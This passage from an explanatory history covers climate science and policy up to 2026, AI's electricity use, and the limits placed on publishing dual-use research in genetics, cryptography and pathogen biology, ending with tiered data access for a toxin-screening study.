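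Spitler is right that Exxon had no secret theory of the climate. Some of its best forecasts appeared in open publications, and the study itself found that the company knew about as much as academic scientists did. But the main complaint is that executives told the public that the field knew very little, which is harder to excuse because Exxon's own scientists had kept up with it. The margins of error do make the forecasts harder to contradict, but none of those margins included a future without warming.

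The public statements that Supran and colleagues quote nearly all date from the 1990s or later, and the memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" dates from 1988. Exxon's campaign may therefore explain a lot about the following decades, but not why governments had done so little by 1988.

### Why early knowledge brought so little action

Before Keeling's measurements, scientific uncertainty was a good enough reason not to act. Nobody knew whether carbon dioxide was accumulating, the best-known objection to the theory stood until 1956, and both Arrhenius and Callendar had welcomed a warmer world. Temperatures added to the uncertainty. The world stopped warming around 1940 and cooled slightly until the 1970s, probably in large part because of sulphur pollution. Some scientists wondered about a new ice age, although a later survey found that only about 14 per cent of papers on the subject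 from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling.

By 1979 uncertainty was a weaker excuse for inaction, since even the bottom of Charney's range meant a noticeable change. In 1983 another committee of the National Academy of Sciences accepted much the same range but advised against moving away from fossil fuels yet. Its members expected people to adapt and thought a few more years of research would be worth more than an early start. Their views differed from Hansen's later, more urgent ones mostly on costs and timing, and much less on physics.

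Because warming lagged behind emissions, waiting to act seemed to do little harm. Coal burned in London did both immediate and delayed damage. In December 1952 a thick smog killed at least 4,000 people within weeks, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. Londoners could see the smoke, it hurt the people who made it, and the air cleared soon after they changed fuels. The carbon dioxide from the same chimneys was invisible and spread around the world, and much of it is still warming the planet for people who were not yet born. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people other than those who cause it.

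By the time the evidence was strong, economies depended on fossil fuels. Yearly emissions had grown more than tenfold between Arrhenius's paper and Charney's, and coal, oil and gas supplied around nine-tenths of the world's commercial energy. Power stations last about forty years, and people had built whole suburbs assuming that everyone would drive. This fits Riebe and colleagues' remark about technology in general, that harm becomes clearer as it becomes harder to prevent.

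Dependence on fossil fuels made change expensive but not impossible. France decided in 1974 to replace oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones because the price of imported oil had quadrupled, which voters had noticed at once. By the late 1980s, reactors supplied about 70 per cent of the country's electricity.

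## Responses to climate change, 1988–2026

Unlike France in 1974, a government that wanted to cut fuel use to protect the climate had to ask people to pay for benefits they might never see. When governments took up the problem in 1988, they started by setting up a way to agree on the facts, which cost less than cutting fuel use.

### How the IPCC works

That year two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its 195 members are governments. The panel does no research of its own. Every five to eight years, several hundred unpaid scientists review what other researchers have published:

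1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors, and a board of scientists chooses among the nominees.
2. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it.
3. Governments and experts comment on a second draft. The authors have to answer every comment, and the 2021 volume on physical science drew about 78,000.
4. The authors finish the chapters, which run to thousands of pages, and draft a summary of a few dozen.
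5. Government delegates meet for a week or more and go through the summary line by line. They have to agree on every sentence, but the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters.

The last step is the main reason ministers take the reports seriously. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it at the next negotiation. Even the big oil exporters accepted the statements in this table.

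| Year | What the IPCC concluded about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the recent warming (at least 66% probability) |
| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence extremely likely the main cause (at least 95%) |
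| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet |

Critics object that the process is slow and lets governments remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut graphs that showed emissions by countries' income group, because fast-growing countries feared that rivals would use them in treaty talks. The graphs stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. But the panel's most embarrassing mistake, a 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers might vanish by 2035, was in a chapter, which governments accept as a whole, and never reached the summary.

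The need for consensus also lets governments delay scientific reports. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes a long dispute over when to publish the next three main reports. Some governments want all of them in 2028, in time for an official review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029, and say that rushing to meet a political deadline would politicise the science. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row that failed to settle the timetable. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments agreed in December to fund another year's work but put off the timetable again.

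### Organised doubt

The IPCC's 1995 statement led the physicist Frederick Seitz to accuse one of its authors, Ben Santer, of corrupting peer review. Writing in the Wall Street Journal, Seitz objected that Santer had changed a chapter after the governments' meeting. Santer had made the changes to answer reviewers' comments, as the panel's rules required. Seitz was a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences and had earlier advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on its research programme. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow Seitz and a few other physicists, several of whom had made their careers in Cold War weapons science, through disputes over smoking, acid rain and the ozone layer. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists acted less for money than out of fear that environmental rules would lead to socialism.

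Industry documents are stronger evidence of a campaign, because they show what companies knew. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal and car companies, told the public that the science was unsettled. But in 1995 its own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". Three years later, a team assembled by the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Exxon, whose scientists had forecast the warming accurately, belonged to both organisations.

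It's much harder to say how many years of delay the campaign caused. It probably did the most damage in the United States, where climate change became a partisan issue. But the Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and senators could hold that position without doubting the science. Governments in Europe and Japan, which faced less organised denial, also kept approving coal-fired power stations.

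### A tonne that costs $50 to cut

Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. The world gains $150. But a country that bears 5 per cent of the damage avoids only $10, so it loses $40 by making the cut. It would have to bear a quarter of all the damage to break even.

If the world consisted of twenty such countries, they would all gain from an agreement to cut a tonne each. Each would gain even more by breaking the agreement while the other nineteen kept it. The last three rows of the table show what could make it worthwhile for one country to act alone.

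| Situation | The country pays | The country gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cuts a tonne alone | $50 | $10 | −$40 |
| All twenty cut a tonne | $50 | $200 | +$150 |
| The other nineteen cut and it doesn't | $0 | $190 | +$190 |
| Technology lowers the cost to $5 | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| The cut also prevents $45 of local illness from smoke | $50 | $55 | +$5 |
| The cut saves $45 in charges at a foreign border | $50 | $55 | +$5 |

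Governments sometimes calculate this way. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and gave less weight to future damage, which reduced the official value of preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions from about $50 to less than $10.

The side benefits of cutting emissions help most where the air is dirty, though a chimney filter may clean the air for less than a new power station. Trade measures affect only the goods a country exports. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and fertilizer into the European Union have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. They owe less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, which gives other governments a reason to tax the carbon and collect the money themselves.

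Real governments aren't purely selfish, and some have cut emissions at a net cost to themselves. They also have to deal with people at home who lose from the cuts. A coal miner notices losing a job much more than a voter notices avoiding a few dollars of climate damage.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments had recently solved a problem that looked similar. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their production of CFCs, and they soon strengthened it to a ban. Every country eventually joined. Production has fallen by about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around the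 2060s.

The balance of costs and benefits was much more favourable for cutting CFCs than it is for cutting carbon dioxide. American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than it would spend, even if no other country acted. At most a few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market and could also sell the replacements. Substitutes were not all ready in 1987, but DuPont had said it could supply them in about five years if there was a market, which the treaty created.

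The negotiators also dealt with free riders. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members helped pay poorer members' costs of switching away from CFCs. Copying these clauses into a climate treaty would be hard, because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy and are used to make nearly every traded product. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty has probably prevented more warming than the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding targets.

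### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Industrialised countries | Every member |
| Who sets the amount | Negotiators, in the treaty | Each government for itself |
| What is binding | The target, about 5% below 1990 on average by 2008–2012 | Submitting a new pledge every five years and reporting on it |
| Penalty for missing it | Make up the shortfall later, plus 30% | None |
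| World fossil emissions of carbon dioxide | From about 24 to 35 billion tonnes a year, 1997–2012 | From about 35 to 38 billion tonnes a year, 2015–2026 |

All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets for 2008 to 2012, at least on paper. Some bought credits from abroad, and Russia and its neighbours met theirs because their industries had collapsed before the treaty was signed. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and the penalty for missing a target applied only to countries that stayed. Meanwhile, China, which had no target, nearly tripled its emissions.

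The Paris Agreement gave countries less reason to leave. Members aim to keep warming well below 2 °C and try to limit it to 1.5 °C, but nobody can force a government to pledge its share. Emissions have grown more slowly since then. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* reports that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3 per cent a year in the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent in the decade before.

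It is unclear how much credit the treaty's voluntary pledges deserve for that, because China's building boom slowed in the same years and clean energy became much cheaper. The pledges may have encouraged governments to support clean energy, though several had started doing so long before Paris.

### Solar panels and batteries

In the 1970s Exxon financed a company that reduced the price of solar panels from about $100 a watt to $20. By the mid-2020s, panels sold in bulk for around 10 cents a watt. The price has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the number of panels ever made has doubled, because manufacturers learn to waste less material and build larger factories. At that rate, ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, reduce the price to roughly a tenth of its original level. The price of battery packs has also fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2010.

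Public money drove much of this. From 2000, German law guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, which customers paid for through their bills. The carbon dioxide that the early panels saved in cloudy Germany hardly justified the expense. But the guarantee created a large market, Chinese companies built factories to supply it, often with low-interest state loans, and everyone else could buy cheap panels. Germans paid most of the cost while the benefits spread worldwide, which is the reverse of the usual climate problem.

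The International Energy Agency reports in *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* that solar power met more than a quarter of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, and that about one in four new cars was electric. This is a good but incomplete example of Bacon's hope that the mechanical arts can undo their own harm, because clean energy has to grow faster than demand before people burn less fuel, and solar panels don't remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. The Global Carbon Project calculates that new methods of removing it, not counting tree planting, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions.

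### Temperatures, emissions and politics in 2026

WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average temperature from January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the late nineteenth century. An El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, was still strengthening, and forecasters expected it to reach record strength by December. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, put the chance that 2026 as a whole would exceed 1.5 °C at over 99 per cent, according to a Chinese news article by 潘 (2026), *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*. One or two such years don't breach the Paris goal, which refers to the long-term average. But at the current rate, people will emit in about three and a half years enough carbon dioxide to breach it.

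Fossil emissions fell by a projected 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. They fell in China, the United States and the European Union but rose by 4.4 per cent in India. Much of the decline came from oil, which became scarce and expensive when the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Forest damage and peat fires in a dry Southeast Asia more than offset the decline in fossil emissions. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that total emissions were therefore the highest of any year.

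The International Energy Agency (IEA) thinks that carbon dioxide emissions from energy may have peaked in 2025. Simon Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's director sees the oil crisis "turbocharging" the switch to electricity. Glen Peters, one of the scientists behind the carbon figures, warns that a one-year drop isn't a peak unless lasting changes cause it. Emissions also fell in 2009 and 2020 but soon recovered. Even with a peak, the agency expects at least 2.4 °C of warming this century. Around the time of the Paris conference, forecasts based on existing policies were mostly between 3 and 4 °C.

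Governments at COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, failed to agree on its main political text. They decide on such texts by consensus because they have never adopted voting rules. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the Europeans. They say many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance and on trade measures such as the European carbon charge. The two accounts are compatible, since the Europeans wanted a commitment that others would not make.

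Delegates did adopt 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries also signed a voluntary target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of consumers' energy by 2035. A group of countries can set such a target without every country's consent, but it doesn't bind those that stay out.

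The United States Congress cut tax credits for clean energy in 2025. In January 2026 the country left the Paris Agreement for the second time, and President Trump announced that it would also leave the IPCC and the 1992 convention underlying the climate talks. In February his administration revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. Several states and environmental groups sued. American emissions were nevertheless projected to fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, mainly because power stations were burning less coal after a spike in 2025.

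Leaving the treaties may not end a country's legal duties. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, which Vanuatu and other island states had campaigned for, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that customary international law, as well as the treaties, requires countries to prevent significant harm to the climate. The judges wrote that a Paris pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, which limits a government's freedom to set a weak one. A government that fails in its duty, for example by subsidising fossil fuels, may owe compensation. The opinion isn't binding, but lawyers can now cite it in national courts. Anyone seeking compensation would have to show a sufficiently direct link between a particular country's conduct and the damage, which is hard when the damage comes from everyone's emissions together.

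### Electricity for AI

AI has become a new source of by-product harm, because data centres emit carbon dioxide indirectly when they run on power from coal or gas. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, cites a slightly higher figure of about 1,000 from the agency's November outlook. Emissions depend on where companies build the centres. By 2030 the agency expects gas to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI centres in China, and renewables to supply about 70 per cent in the European Union.

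Efficiency alone has not held down AI's energy demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but more people are using AI, and for bigger jobs. Making a video or running an agent (an AI system that carries out a long task by itself) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, less than 1 per cent of today's fossil emissions. Its report *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by around 5 per cent in the same year. AI can tune factory processes, forecast wind and sunshine for grid operators, and reduce heating in empty rooms. If energy-related emissions were 30 billion tonnes, a 5 per cent cut would be 1.5 billion tonnes,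 more than four times the projected emissions from data centres.

The comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefits. Data centres cause emissions as soon as they run, but the savings depend on thousands of companies changing how they work, and many lack the data or skilled staff. Cheap self-driving cars could draw passengers away from trains, and oil companies already use AI to find and extract more oil and gas. Economic growth may matter more than any of these. The IEA calculates that growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3 per cent, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. The estimated savings include only known applications, and could be far larger if AI helps researchers invent a much better battery or a cheap way to make clean steel.

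## Limits on publication in cryptography and biology, 1975–2026

Keeping climate science secret would not have prevented any warming, because burning coal has the same effect whether or not anyone understands it. Secrecy helps only when someone who wants to do harm has to learn something first. In 1939, physicists tried to withhold results on fission to prevent such misuse, with no rules to guide them. From the 1970s, biologists and cryptographers faced similar decisions, and governments gradually wrote rules for them.

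### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

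In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow the pause. They replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest work on an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous germs, stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of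 Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience with the bacteria.

Nobody has documented an epidemic caused by recombinant bacteria. Either the precautions worked or the danger was small to begin with. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to believe the danger was small.

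The Asilomar organisers had left deliberate misuse and the wider ethics of altering genes off the agenda because they wanted an agreement on safety within a few days. This was a serious omission, since the Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while it was setting up a secret programme to develop germ weapons with genetic engineering. Weakened bacteria are a good precaution against accidents, but someone who wants to cause disease can choose a stronger strain.

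Critics also objected that scientists had settled a question of public safety mostly among themselves. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for about half a year while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let it go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's.

The NIH guidelines have lasted nearly fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk research.

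### The NSA and the cryptographers

The Asilomar rules restricted experiments but not publication. In cryptography, publication itself was the problem, because anyone with a computer and a good description of a cipher can use the cipher.

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on ciphers, and they did it in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. A year later three researchers at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, devised a practical system in which each user publishes one key to lock messages and keeps another to unlock them. Such public-key encryption now protects bank transfers and online shopping, but it also protects foreign governments and criminals from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States.

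In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, that publishing cryptography research might violate the arms export law, which covered encryption. He wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The government prosecuted no one, but the letter led MIT to stop mailing out its paper on RSA encryption for several months. Stanford's lawyers doubted they could protect students from prosecution, so at a conference that October Martin Hellman presented two students' work while they stood beside him.

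Patent law gave officials a more direct power to order inventors to keep their work secret. In 1978 they ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his cipher device secret or risk prison. They withdrew the order within two months, after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to negotiate. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA officials recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency for review before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and would harm research on civilian privacy.

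The agency objected to few papers. The best-known case involved new ciphers that Ralph Merkle, one of the students from 1977, had designed at Xerox. The NSA asked the company not to publish them, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet in 1989. Voluntary review could keep a paper secret only if everyone who saw the manuscript cooperated.

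Official secrecy lasted longer, with mixed results. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the MIT system in 1973, but GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. The secret was of little use after 1977, when the Americans found the method themselves. Around 1974, IBM engineers designing the American encryption standard found a powerful general method of attacking ciphers. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, told nobody why. The method stayed unpublished until Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered it around 1990. Designers elsewhere therefore had no warning of it, and a Japanese cipher from the 1980s proved very weak against it.

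### Classified or free

By 1982 American officials were worried about Soviet spies obtaining Western technology in general. That August the Defense Department objected to papers at an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about a hundred of them, although none was classified. The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel to study the problem. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, led the panel, and the intelligence agencies gave its members secret briefings.

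The Corson report, published in 1982, concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of useful technology, but that very little of it came from open university research. Most came through spying, legal purchases and resale by other countries. The panel thought that the United States would gain more security from staying ahead in research than from hiding it. It would allow limits on unclassified work only if all of these were true:

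- The field was moving quickly from basic science to applications.
- The technology had direct military uses.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources kept the information equally secure.

The fourth test is the hardest to meet, and it explains much of the history of cryptography, because withholding a result has little effect if someone else is about to publish it.

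President Reagan's directive of September 1985, NSDD-189, simplified the rule. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. Otherwise nobody should restrict how scientists do or report the work, except as the law provides. Researchers could now know before they began whether their work would be restricted, which Davida and the scientists in San Diego could not. But the exception left export law in place, and officials kept using that law against encryption software in the 1990s.

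The directive suited technology that a government wanted to keep from a rival state, but it suits a study of an infectious disease much less well. Classification would withhold the results from most of the doctors and vaccine makers around the world who may need them. An American classification order also can't stop a laboratory in another country from publishing.

### Mousepox and seven kinds of experiment

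The Australian mousepox paper of 2001 came from research with no military purpose. The researchers wanted to make mice infertile to protect crops, but the virus they altered unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. Bezuidenhout and Rappert (2012) recount in *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences* that the researchers saw that someone might try the same with smallpox, and drew attention to the danger themselves. Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, said they wanted to warn the public and to make other scientists careful.

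A warning of this kind needs enough detail to convince people, and that detail may also let someone copy the work. The researchers could perhaps have told only health authorities, but other laboratories might then have made a similar virus by accident without knowing the risk.

After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five Americans, the National Academies asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to study the misuse of biotechnology. The Fink report, released in late 2003 and dated 2004, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved discussion before anyone did them or published them in full. In Fink's words, "open communication offers the best security against bioterrorism," and the report warned against too much secrecy because defences against disease depend on the same research.

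The government set up the advisory board that the report had proposed, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board distinguished "dual-use research", a label that fits almost any biology, from "dual-use research of concern", the small part most open to misuse. This distinction made the problem manageable because officials could now review particular projects.

A second report, by a committee under Stanley Lemon and David Relman in 2006, looked instead at how a new threat might arise from many harmless advances in different countries. Bezuidenhout and Rappert point out that officials mostly followed Fink's approach. A committee can review a single paper more easily than a trend, but if it reviews papers one at a time, it may approve every step towards something dangerous.

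### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had paid for both studies. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes health officials should look for in wild strains.

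In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, but both journals delayed publication. In January 2012 the leading researchers in the field announced a sixty-day halt to such experiments. The halt lasted until January 2013, and new American rules followed a month later, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

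The board changed its mind at the end of March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It had several reasons:

- The revised papers made the danger clearer. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it.
- Officials gave the board new information about how the results could help people who monitor wild strains.
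- Nobody had found a practical and legal way to give the missing details only to those who needed them.

The first two reasons concern the evidence, and a board should change its mind when the evidence changes. The third would have applied even if the virus had been deadlier. One dissenting member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. By the time of the meeting, Fouchier had described the work at a conference, and reviewers and officials had copies of the papers. The Dutch government delayed his paper by requiring him to obtain an export licence, under a law written for goods, before he could send the revised version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

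### From review to a ban on funding

The day before the board met in March 2012, the United States government ordered its agencies to review the research they funded on fifteen dangerous germs and toxins. From September 2015, universities also had to conduct their own reviews. In October 2014, the government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. It resumed funding them in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest.

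The COVID-19 pandemic renewed the argument, partly because the United States had funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, where the first known outbreak occurred. In May 2024 the White House combined the separate reviews in one policy that covered more experiments. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy was still narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found that people on both sides liked it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would learn so little about the reviewers' decisions.

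Universities prepared to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger properties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

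The new policy bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes. The outcomes closely resemble those on the Fink committee's list.

| Fink committee, 2004: discuss first | US policy, 2026: no federal money |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Weakening immunity or a vaccine's effect |
| Resistance to antibiotics or antivirals | Resistance to useful treatments |
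| Greater virulence | More harmful effects, including mirror organisms |
| Easier transmission | Greater stability, transmission or spread |
| Different hosts | Different hosts or tissues |
| Evading diagnostic tests | Evading detection |
| Making germs or toxins into weapons | No separate category |
| No separate category | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No separate category | Re-creating an extinct germ |

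Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

Scientists have to judge in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national review body makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days. The body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists judged to be outside the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. Purely computational research stays legal, even if it produces a design for a dangerous germ, unless it involves a listed foreign country or institution. The policy also doesn't forbid privately funded work, and forbidding it would take a new law.

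The policy covers publication in much less detail. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and a project's safety plan may include warning a publisher before submitting a paper. Editors "could consider" a stricter review. The shift toward funding decisions is sensible in one respect, because by the time the bird flu papers reached the board, the viruses existed and the results were spreading. Funding decisions come earlier, but they also come when people know least about what an experiment will show, and at that stage the mousepox researchers would have had no reason to declare a danger.

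Doctors need to know how tuberculosis becomes resistant to drugs, and a laboratory that studies this may produce a resistant strain. Whether the policy allows such work depends on how strictly one reads its condition about serious harm to society. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible readings run "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who had welcomed much of the 2024 policy, thought the new one was meant to discourage research on infectious disease in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an officer of the American Society for Microbiology who would rather spend money on safer laboratories than prohibit the work.

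The rules that would settle these questions were due in mid-November 2026, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed them as pending that month. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all the suspended projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. A Chinese news article, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. If that is right, the early suspensions fell heavily on research into a slow-spreading, usually curable disease that is very different from the pandemic viruses that prompted the rules.

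The government has also restricted materials. According to Harvard Medical School, scientists with NIH grants will have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. Screening can stop a would-be attacker who has already read the paper, and it burdens honest researchers very little.

### Weighing unknown probabilities

Reviewers need a way to compare a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster. The philosopher Thomas Douglas discusses an expected-value approach in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013). The basic method is to list the possible results of each choice, multiply each result's value by its probability, add the products for each choice, and pick the choice with the highest total.

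Suppose publishing a paper would save 1,000 lives through better vaccines but might help someone carry out an attack that kills a million people.

| Added chance of the attack | Expected deaths | Lives saved minus expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | −9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | +900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | +999 |

The decision depends on whether the added chance is above or below one in a thousand, and nobody knows which it is. Terrorists have attacked with germs too rarely for past attacks to provide a useful frequency. Bezuidenhout and Rappert report sceptics who put the chance very low, because even well-funded groups and states have had trouble making germs into weapons. Others could reply that this was true in the past, and that the disputed papers might make it easier. Two sensible reviewers could easily give estimates that differ by a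 factor of a thousand, and so reach opposite decisions using the same arithmetic.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which facts to look for. It should count only the risk that publication adds, so the Corson panel's question about other sources matters a great deal. If the risk would be spread evenly over twenty years and another laboratory would publish in two, withholding the paper removes only a tenth of the risk. The benefits need the same scrutiny, since authors have reason to promise vaccines that may never come. Waiting also has value, because a journal can still print the paper later but can't recall it once it is published.

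Under a precautionary rule, reviewers would block anything that might lead to disaster, so they wouldn't need to estimate probabilities. But withholding research on a virus could also lead to disaster, if the virus evolves naturally and nobody is ready.

### Sharing the details with vetted researchers

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft found a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing, as the bird flu board had wanted. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues had discovered that AI software could redesign known toxins so that some DNA suppliers' screening programs missed them. They told the suppliers and government officials privately and helped write a fix. After the update, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to work. The team published its findings in *Science* that October, about two years after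 starting the work.

The paper describes the problem but leaves out the sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, keeps the withheld material in several tiers according to how dangerous it is. Applicants say who they are and why they want the data, experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the data. The organisation can also release material once it is no longer dangerous.

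This arrangement lets other scientists check the work, which complete secrecy prevents. But it relies on a small committee's judgement, and a capable researcher at an unknown university may find it harder to get access than a mediocre researcher at a famous one. A copy can also leak, as Merkle's paper did, and each new user makes a leak slightly more likely.

### Delays, costs and harm averted

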